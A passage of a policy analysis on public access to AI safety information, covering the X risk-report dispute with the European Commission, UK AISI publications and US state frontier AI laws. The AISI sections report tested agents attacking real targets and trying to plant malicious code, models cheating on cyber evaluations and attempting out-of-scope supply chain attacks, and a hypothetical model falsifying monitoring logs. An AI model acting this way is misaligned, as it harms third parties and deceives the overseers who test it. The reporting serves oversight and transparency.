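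In the second refusal, officials also seem to have confused two laws. According to the Ombudsman, they described the investigation's purpose as ensuring fair markets where "gatekeepers" offer services, which is the purpose of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies. They may have adapted the text from another case, which is easier to do when they don't have to discuss the document itself.

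Fanta complained in September 2024 to Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, whose staff inspected the unredacted report. On 15 November, she gave her preliminary view that it was unreasonable to presume that a risk report under the DSA was confidential. The Commission itself acknowledged that no court had established such a presumption for DSA investigations (European Ombudsman, 2024).

X published a redacted version of its risk report on 27 November, the last day the law allowed. Fanta said key parts were missing. O'Reilly had already warned that publication by X would not settle the matter, because a company deciding what to publish applies a different test from an institution answering a request.

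It is unclear whether the Commission examined each of X's redactions and agreed with them, or simply left them alone. In March 2025 it told the Ombudsman that it assesses the redactions platforms make and the reasons they give. But it did not share any assessment of X's redactions, so the Ombudsman could not review one. A year later, the Commission said only that it had not contested them.

On 3 November 2025 Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor, recommended that the Commission assess the report individually and give the widest possible access, including to passages X had redacted. She also recommended that it give specific reasons for anything it still withheld. The European Commission (2026) rejected the recommendation on 19 February. Anjinho confirmed her finding of maladministration on 7 May 2026, two years and seven months after Fanta's request.

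### The Commission's arguments and the Ombudsman's answers

The Commission mainly argued that outsiders have no more right to a DSA file than to a State aid or merger file. The DSA gives the company under investigation access to the file, and the Commission inferred that nobody else should have it. The law also requires professional secrecy, so platforms can expect the Commission not to pass on what they send.

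Anjinho replied that the laws on State aid and mergers aim mainly to protect confidentiality, whereas the DSA aims for public scrutiny. X had to publish its report whether or not the Commission was investigating it, and the deadline would often fall before an investigation ended. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) concludes that X could not expect secrecy for an entire document that it would have to publish. This argument is strong but depends heavily on the duty to publish.

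The Commission also argued that early release would harm the independent audit, because public reactions might interfere with the auditors' work. But the DSA sets only a deadline for publication, and Anjinho pointed out that several platforms had published later reports before their audits were finished. The Commission had itself published details of its suspicions about X during the audit. In 2026 it did not repeat its argument about harm to the audit.

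The Commission also objected that releasing the report before X did would take away X's right to redact it. The Commission thought that asking X for its views would not solve the problem. If X did not reply, officials would have to judge highly sensitive material themselves, and X might sue if they got it wrong. Anjinho answered that on this reasoning no institution could ever release a document written by an outsider, since the outsider might not reply. An institution has to make its own assessment even when the company does respond.

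The Commission's own rules support Anjinho. Under Article 12, if a company does not answer in time, the Commission decides whether an exception applies. If it intends to release a document over the company's objection, it must tell the company and wait ten working days, during which the company can ask the General Court to stop the release. Anjinho did not address the risk of litigation separately, but the rules already provide for it. The objection about X's right to redact also became much weaker once X had published its own version.

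The Commission feared that disclosure would destroy companies' trust and make them reluctant to cooperate. Anjinho thought this unlikely because platforms have a legal duty to provide information and the Commission can fine them for failing to. The Commission's concern has some basis, since fines are better at getting a company to hand over a report than to write it frankly. But X already knew that it would have to publish most of this report, so the risk of disclosure could have made it less frank only in the passages it expected to redact. The Commission could still have protected those that were truly sensitive.

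In its reply to the recommendation, the Commission added that wanting to check whether X obeyed the DSA was a private interest, like a defendant's interest in defending himself in court. This was its weakest argument, because a year earlier it had acknowledged a "prominent public interest" behind the DSA's transparency rules. Anjinho replied that large platforms can enable identity theft, sexual violence and violations of children's rights, and that people need information about these risks to decide whether to use a service and whether the law should change. She ruled that the Commission should have considered Fanta's arguments that this public interest outweighed X's interest, but she did not rule that it did.

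### Rules that presume secrecy

The Commission does not have to follow the Ombudsman's findings. Its rules say that it "shall" adopt a new decision implementing the judgment if a court annuls a refusal, but only that it "may" do so in response to the Ombudsman's recommendations. In 2025 the Ombudsman closed 104 cases about access to Commission documents and found maladministration in eight. The Commission cites these figures in its own favour in its annual report, writing of maladministration in "eight cases only". One of the eight was the X case, in which the Commission later rejected the Ombudsman's recommendation.

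In December 2024, while the Ombudsman was examining the case, the Commission adopted new access rules. The rules list types of document that the Commission presumes it must withhold, including those in "procedures under the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act". To get access, an applicant must show an overriding public interest, which is hard to do without having read the document. For some categories, such as court proceedings, the presumption applies only while the case is open, but the DSA entry has no such limit, so the Commission could withhold documents long after a case has ended.

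Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* quotes an internal briefing note describing the list as a codification of existing case law. The group points out that no judgment had established a presumption for DSA files. It has an interest in the outcome because the Commission had refused the group's requests for merger documents, but the Commission's admission to O'Reilly supports its point.

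The rules came too late to justify the June 2024 refusal, although the Commission later cited them to the Ombudsman to support its position. Courts may also give them little weight, because the General Court held in a case against the Council that an institution cannot use its own acts to determine how far its transparency duties go.

Two legal challenges could settle the question. The campaign group Access Info brought the first with two individuals, as it announced in *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission's new access to documents rules* (2025). They argue that parts of the rules violate Regulation 1049/2001, the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, first asked the Commission to review the rules internally. It went to court on 22 September 2025, as Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU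 Court of Justice* (2025) reports. The General Court decided neither case that year and appears to have issued no judgment since. Anjinho has declined to take a position on the rules themselves until the court decides.

In October 2024 the Commission also refused to release Wikipedia's risk reports for 2023 and 2024, where the commercial harm is harder to see. It cited the commercial interests of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site. Fanta (2024), applying for a review in *Wikipedia DSA risk assessment*, accepted that a non-profit can have commercial interests. But Wikipedia sells no advertising and does not charge its readers, and he asked what market position the reports could damage.

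### What the Commission announces about DSA cases

The Commission is much more open about its own actions under the DSA than about the documents behind them. Article 80 requires it to publish its main decisions, including those that impose a fine or make a company's commitments binding. It must name the company and state the decision's main content and any penalty, while taking account of confidential information.

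The Commission also makes announcements before it reaches a decision. In December 2023, it announced that it had opened the investigation into X and said which issues it was examining. On 12 July 2024, three weeks after the second refusal to Fanta, it announced preliminary findings against X.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that this practice does not give anyone a right to documents. This is a fair point, because publishing a summary of a case does not commit a regulator to publishing the file. Anjinho replied more narrowly that, when deciding on Fanta's request, the Commission should have considered what it had already made public.

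The Commission's practice under the DSA is a useful precedent for the AI Office. The DSA binds the Commission to professional secrecy, much as Article 78 of the AI Act binds it to confidentiality, but the Commission still names companies when it opens cases and sends preliminary findings. It could name AI companies at the same stages without a change in the law. However, its 2026 regulation on AI fines has no equivalent of Article 80 of the DSA.

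### Whether the argument works for AI files

If a journalist asked the Commission for the full safety report on Halvorsen's model, Tern, the request would closely resemble Fanta's, but the two reports fall under different laws.

| | X's risk report | The full safety report on Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | The DSA requires X to publish it | None in the AI Act; if Halvorsen has signed the Code of Practice, it publishes a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce risk |
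| Deadline | Three months after X receives the audit | None in the AI Act |
| What the company may leave out | Confidential information, with reasons given to the Commission | From the summary, anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information |
| The Commission's 2024 list | Names DSA procedures | Does not name the AI Act, but includes "comparable administrative procedures" |

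Anjinho's main argument is weaker here. She could say that EU lawmakers had decided the public should see X's report and had set a deadline, but they made no such decision about Tern's report. Halvorsen could reasonably expect the Commission to keep more of it confidential, and the Commission could more plausibly compare its AI files to merger files. It could add that a description of Tern's safeguards might help someone get around them.

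The argument about trust is also stronger for some AI documents, because the AI Office relies partly on information that companies volunteer, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their models escaped from tests in 2026. A company that expected the Commission to release what it volunteered might wait for a formal demand instead.

Even so, this does not justify a presumption that covers everything in an AI file. No court is known to have approved one for the AI Act. The Code provides for a public summary, which suggests that companies can disclose part of a safety report without harm. Once the Commission had opened proceedings, it could make Halvorsen justify each redaction, so it could hardly claim that it could not judge what was sensitive. The public has at least as much interest in whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon as in how a social network handles illegal content.

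A journalist would have the best chance with documents that someone has already decided to make public. A request for a provider's mandatory training summary, if the Commission held a copy, would closely resemble Fanta's. So would a request for any part of the safety report that Halvorsen had published itself. If Halvorsen had put the 9% failure rate in a blog post, the Commission could not easily argue that releasing the same figure would harm the company. Under the 2024 rules, if a company has already disclosed a document, the Commission must release it without consulting the company.

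To obtain unpublished material, the journalist would need evidence of an overriding public interest specific to Tern. A general appeal to AI safety would probably fail, since the Commission dismissed Fanta's similar appeal. Evidence that Tern had already given someone dangerous help would make a better case for releasing the test result, though not the 400 test requests. The journalist could also cite rulings on medicines, in which EU courts have upheld a regulator's decision to release company trial reports.

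A ruling against the Commission's 2024 rules would help more than any of this. If the General Court decided that the Commission cannot extend the presumption to new areas on its own, officials would have to read Tern's report before refusing to release it, unless a court approved a presumption for AI files. If the General Court upheld the rules, the Commission could rely on the phrase "comparable administrative procedures", and future applicants would find it much harder to get access.

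AI developers also release new versions often, so a journalist who waited as long as Fanta might receive a report on a model that Halvorsen no longer sold. Successive safety reports may cover much of the same ground. Anjinho made a similar point about platforms' annual reports, warning that one long investigation could keep several years of them from the public even if it dealt with only a few of the risks they covered.

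Even if the Commission refuses access, a request can reveal whether a case exists. The right covers documents, so the Commission does not have to answer questions or compile a list of companies under examination. But when it refuses access, it must normally list the documents it is withholding, at least by category. When it refused access in the Wikipedia case, it identified both reports by title, year and reference number. A journalist who asked for all formal information requests to Halvorsen might therefore learn from the refusal that at least one existed. The Commission can withhold even this list if disclosing it would harm a protected interest, but it would then have to argue that the mere existence of a letter was sensitive.

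## UK and US government testing institutes: publishing by agreement

Unlike the AI Office, the British and American testing institutes cannot order a developer to provide a model. They can test closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, only if the developer agrees. A company that disliked what the institutes published could withhold its next model, which might make them cautious about publishing. Yet in 2026 the British institute named models and published several results that reflected badly on the companies it depends on for access.

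### The institutes and their agreements

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. Neither is a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

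OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both institutes, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI has also announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The terms that matter most for publication do not appear to be public, so outsiders do not know whether a developer has a right to see results first, whether it can object to them, or what an institute has promised never to publish.

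One early example is CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, and in July 2025 they worked together to find and fix security flaws. CAISI discovered two new vulnerabilities, and its test attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI described the work publicly in September. It learned of the flaws before the public did, which is sensible when anyone who knew of them might exploit them.

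Voluntary access can also be brief, and testers with little time can miss a dangerous capability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Four British publications of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had received early access to the model. AISI published its results later that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking challenges. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours.

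AISI gave the number of runs behind each figure, and its chart of the simulated attack showed the lowest and highest results. AISI also explained that it could not tell whether the model could break into a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

In July AISI published results for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, which it named. It also reported that a long test run cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI said it had made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and had probably underestimated them slightly.

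The August report described a failure in AISI's own testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. AISI had given AI agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

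AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also published the number of runs for each model, so readers can work out that Mythos 5 accounted for about a third of the runs but nearly nine-tenths of the actions. AISI explained that most of the actions came from one long episode involving a single agent, which weakens the comparison. It warned that it could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

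AISI also admitted that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the task within the intended scope, and that it had no system for monitoring the runs live. It told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing, and planned a review by METR, an independent evaluator. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the findings on 4 August, a week after AISI discovered the problem.

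The developers prepared their own accounts. OpenAI published further details of the instructions, which listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. Anthropic said it would assess the transcripts itself. In October AISI published posts on its new security measures and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Outsiders could compare these accounts, which they could not have done if AISI had settled the matter privately with the companies.

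Before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, AISI tested it, this time in a simulation and again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI's main caveat was that Astra might have detected signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour.

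AISI published these findings on 28 September, but OpenAI had known of similar ones for weeks. On launch day, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanies the model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the card described independent tests in which Astra attempted supply chain attacks, but that the launch announcement left them out. By 7 September, Forkast had attributed the finding to AISI. AISI's post gave the result more prominence than OpenAI had.

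| Publication | Models named | Results and ranges | What AISI left out | Developer's prior sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview | Yes | Success rates, with lowest and highest runs for the simulated attack | Full transcripts; no reason given | Not stated |
| July, open-weight models | Yes, open and closed | Success rates and costs, with lowest and highest runs for the simulated attack | Separate results for the models it tested in 2025; no reason given | Not stated |
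| August, live internet access | Two of seven in AISI's summary | Counts, with no range | The names of the project and people targeted; no reason given | The developers were helping AISI investigate; whether they saw the report first is not stated |
| September, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Rates for three models; Help Net Security gives no range | No omissions reported | Yes, at least of similar findings |

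Some of these omissions are easy to defend. For example, naming the people an agent had targeted could expose them to more unwanted attention. But readers have to guess at AISI's reasons. AISI could easily have added a sentence to each post explaining what it had left out and why.

Even when a model is tested before release, the public may not get the results until afterwards. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview after Anthropic's announcement, and those on Astra more than three weeks after OpenAI's launch. Customers who want to know about a risk before they start using a model may still have to rely on the developer's own documents.

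### Open and closed models

The institutes might speak more freely about open-weight models, because they need no permission to test them and nobody can withdraw the weights. Their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) seems to fit this idea. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July.

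The institutes named K3 and GLM-5.2 throughout, but in their text they grouped the closed American models together. For instance, K3 reached step 17 of the simulated company attack on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes wrote that four closed models had completed the attack in earlier tests, but didn't name them there. They also included 95% confidence intervals, which show how much a result could vary by chance and are more informative than a range from the lowest run to the highest. K3's interval for overall cyber ability was wider than the others because the estimate came from a single set of 41 tasks.

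The rest of the record does not support the idea that permission decides what gets published. AISI's most damaging results of 2026 were about closed models, which it named. On 21 July, two weeks before its incident report, it announced that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6%. In late 2024, the American institute, under its earlier name, and AISI jointly published evaluations of two closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and named both in the titles.

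AISI also withheld some open-weight results. It called the July comparison its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trailed on cyber tasks. But it had already measured a gap of six to ten months in what it described as internal evaluations of models released between January and September 2025. It did not need a developer's permission to publish those figures, so it must have had another reason for withholding them, perhaps that it did not think they were ready.

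There may be a difference in how the institutes report on safeguards. They stated plainly that K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a summary from DSIT, the British science department, states that testers could get around every system's safeguards in some way and that protection varied between companies. It does not say which companies did worst.

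The risk of misuse could explain this contrast at least as well as the need for permission. Users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so announcing that they are weak gives attackers little new information, but naming the closed model with the weakest safeguards would show them which model to try first.

Outsiders cannot tell from published reports whether the institutes published less often on closed models, because they do not know which tests the institutes ran but never mentioned. Outsiders learned of AISI's 2025 comparison only because AISI referred to it a year later. They could check if each institute listed the models it had tested, even without results.

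### What voluntary access buys

A developer that cooperates willingly can give an institute evidence that few others could get. AISI could turn off the filters on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because it was, in its words, a "trusted testing partner". Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. A company that expected the tester to fine it might hand over less or argue over every request.

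The weakness of this arrangement is that the company can stop cooperating. If Halvorsen let AISI test Tern and AISI published the 9% failure rate, Halvorsen could decline to provide its next model. AISI would have no remedy, whereas the AI Office could order access. Even if Halvorsen never threatened to refuse, the possibility could affect what AISI publishes, because its staff would know they could lose access. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports, which can pay for staff and computers but does not give AISI a right to test anything.

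There is some evidence that voluntary access can survive bad publicity. After the September findings, OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. AISI published those results in December, and they were no more comfortable for the company. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model solved AISI's most difficult simulation in all 12 attempts, although AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI disclosed an error of its own here too, having given the models more access to the simulated network than it intended.

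According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. A developer has every right to reply like this, and a reply does less harm to public knowledge than a veto would. But this case involves only one company, at a time when MPs were calling for legislation, so refusing access would have been politically damaging. AISI might have less freedom if that pressure eased.

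Critics disagree on whether AISI should therefore have legal powers. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance and should be replaced with new statutory powers. The Tony Blair Institute warned that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. Parliament could reconcile the two positions by giving the right of access to a separate regulator and leaving AISI to do the testing.

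### Questions from Parliament

A parliamentary committee has now proposed roughly that. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety. The committee praised AISI's work but warned about relying on companies' goodwill. Under the present arrangement, AISI cannot be sure of seeing a model before its launch or of hearing about incidents, and nothing ensures that anyone will act if it disagrees with a company about a model's safety.

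The committee wants a new law and a new regulator, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of companies' safety claims and delay or ban a model, while AISI would supply technical evidence. Companies would also have to report incidents and near misses. AISI might then lose some of the informality that helps it now, but a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to take part.

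Ministers had resisted similar suggestions for more than a year. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That October, a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions for AISI, and Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer.

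The government's position had softened slightly by July 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of its approach, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports. But he noted that AISI was already receiving recent frontier models before deployment. This describes current access but doesn't address what would happen if a company changed its mind.

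In these exchanges ministers answered for AISI, and most questions were about its powers. MPs could also ask how many models AISI had tested without publishing anything, or whether a developer had ever asked it to remove a finding. AISI could answer both questions without revealing a business secret.

The Prime Minister can release AISI's advice quickly when he wants to. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He had asked AISI to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated 29 November and appeared on the government's website on the afternoon of 30 November. Burnham had also received the findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before AISI published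 them the next day. The speed is encouraging, but a Prime Minister who found the advice awkward could have kept it private.

### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets members of the public request AISI's documents without waiting for a minister to act. The Act covers government departments, and the government set up AISI inside the science department. However, the Act has several exemptions, some of which closely fit AISI's work.

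The most important exemption protects information that a public body obtained from someone else, if whoever supplied it could successfully sue for breach of confidence over its release. It would probably cover Halvorsen's internal documents. It is less likely to cover the 9% failure rate, because AISI would have produced that figure through its own testing. Another exemption covers information that comes from or relates to Britain's intelligence agencies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI designed its harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is part of GCHQ, one of those agencies, so a request for the details of those tests would probably fail.

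AISI could still try to withhold the 9% figure by citing Halvorsen's commercial interests, national security or unfinished research. In each case, the Act requires AISI to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the reasons for secrecy.

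## California, New York and Illinois: redaction rules written into law

The frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois specify what a company must publish, when it may redact a passage, and which reports go only to the state. They leave less to officials' judgment than Britain's Freedom of Information Act, under which officials must often weigh the public interest when someone requests a document. Companies must publicly explain each redaction. The laws exempt all incident reports from public records requests, so the state does not have to explain why it withholds a particular one.

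### What the three laws require

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's is the RAISE Act, and the governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' is SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's could have been enforced in 2026.

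Large parts of the three texts are identical. Each defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers have more duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a framework describing how it manages those risks. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Illinois does not require frameworks until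 2028.

Two kinds of report go only to the state: reports of serious incidents, and regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. California nearly made these summaries public, but according to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the publication rules and made the summaries confidential.

The states differ mainly in who receives the reports, how quickly, and what outsiders eventually get. The New York column follows the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026).

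| | California, as signed in 2025 | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
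| First anonymised summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What a company may black out

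All three laws let a company redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They do not list embarrassment or the risk of losing customers as grounds for redaction. New York's original version also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers, according to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, but lawmakers replaced that version.

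The company must describe and justify each redaction in the published document, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must keep the unredacted version for five years. Halvorsen, for example, might replace a paragraph of its report on Tern with this note: "We removed four sentences on how the filter detects requests about pathogens. Publishing them would help people get around the filter." Readers could not check the claim, but they could ask an expert whether it was plausible. In the EU, the Commission may demand a similar description once it has opened proceedings, but the company does not have to give one to the public.

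The EU procedure is also stronger because the Commission can reject a claim of secrecy. None of the three states assigns an official to compare the published document with the original or provides a procedure for overruling a redaction. An attorney general who sued Halvorsen could probably obtain the original, and the five-year rule would then matter.

A company may not need to redact much, because it has to publish only a summary of its test results. If Halvorsen left the 9% failure rate out of its summary, there would be no redaction for it to describe. The public would then depend on the ban on materially false or misleading statements. A claim that Tern "reliably refuses" dangerous requests could break that rule if Halvorsen knew about the 9%. A vaguer statement, that Halvorsen had tested the safeguards and judged them adequate, would be harder to challenge.

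The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk, but only large developers face the penalty. The same late amendments in California cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million, so a large developer might fear the publicity more than the fine. The EU can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover.

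### An incident report in California

Suppose Halvorsen's engineers use Tern to write code and discover that it has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. They first have to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds involve actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
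- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tern's false logs could qualify.

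Under this narrow definition, a break-in like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, with no injuries and limited damage, would count only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. California's figures might therefore omit some of the incidents that most worried regulators that year.

If Tern's behaviour does qualify, the report goes through these steps:

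1. Halvorsen has 15 days from the discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
2. Its report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.
3. The office reviews the report. The office or the Attorney General may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security.
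4. If a journalist asks for the report under the California Public Records Act, the office can refuse, because SB 53 exempts it.
5. The office includes the incident in its next annual summary, without naming Halvorsen.

The exemption covers the whole report, including the date, and never expires. To justify this limit on public access, as the state constitution requires, the California Legislature wrote that such reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This risk justifies withholding the details of an unfixed flaw, but not the date of the report or a description of a flaw that Halvorsen repaired years ago.

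SB 53 does not expressly forbid the office from announcing that it has received a report. An exemption lets officials refuse a request but does not order them to keep silent. The rule is stricter for summaries of internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see.

California could also miss some incidents because its office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule does not require the company to tell California. New York allows the same arrangement but requires the company to send the state a copy of each federal report.

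### What a journalist could learn from the annual summary

From 1 January 2027, California's office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary, anonymised and aggregated, of the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law does not require the office to publish the summary, but a journalist should be able to get a copy, because the exemption from records requests covers the individual incident reports and not the summary.

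If SB 53 covered only five companies and the summary mentioned two incidents, both involving deception during internal use, the journalist would know that at least one of the five had had a serious problem. If Halvorsen had already admitted to one incident, the journalist would also know that the second was unannounced, and she could ask all five companies about it. If four denied it and one declined to comment, she would have a strong lead but no proof.

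With so few companies, even an incident's type and month might identify the company involved, which gives the office a reason to reveal less. It could decide that only the total number of incidents is anonymous enough to publish. That would show whether reported incidents were becoming more common, but little about their causes. A total of zero would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had happened, that companies had failed to report incidents or that the definition had excluded what happened.

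New York and Illinois will make California's summary easier to use. Both must publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, a form giving details such as the company's owners and offices. New York's duty is already in its code, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Because the three states use the same thresholds, readers can use the lists to infer which companies California probably covers. A journalist could later compare the states' summaries, although differences in timing and coverage would make it hard to match individual incidents.

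New York could go further without a new statute. The law lets the state's office consider additional publication rules, such as rules on information after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to require a company to publish its own account of an incident once the danger had passed. The public would learn much more from that account than from an anonymous total, and the company could still redact real secrets.

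California's Attorney General must also produce an anonymised yearly summary of warnings from companies' safety staff. Leaving out detail is easier to justify here, because a date or a job description could expose an employee to retaliation.

### Independent audits in Illinois

From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the main section of the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this an affirmative audit mandate. In California, a draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

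The company chooses and pays the auditor. It cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a high-level summary and the report itself, with redactions. The report has to cover:

- whether the company has substantially complied
- any material departures from the rules, with the reasons and the auditor's recommendations
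- how well the company's internal controls work
- who carried out the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the method and the kinds of information the auditor examined.

In this compliance audit, Halvorsen's auditor would check whether the company had tested Tern as its framework promised and described the results honestly. The auditor would not have to repeat the 400 requests or decide whether a 9% failure rate was acceptable.

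Under the three laws, the auditor is the only outsider with a right to see unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor checks the section that contains the redaction rules, so it could conclude that Halvorsen had redacted too much. To protect sensitive material, Halvorsen may require the auditor to work on Halvorsen's premises and may ban note-taking and copying.

Halvorsen also redacts the auditor's report before anyone else sees it. Under the rules the Illinois General Assembly passed, the company sends state officials the redacted version, and they have no right to a fuller copy even if they ask for access. If Halvorsen wrongly blacked out a criticism of its own redactions, neither officials nor the public could read it. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials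 to obtain some. They could have let officials read every report in full and kept the same exemption.

### How the public would learn of enforcement

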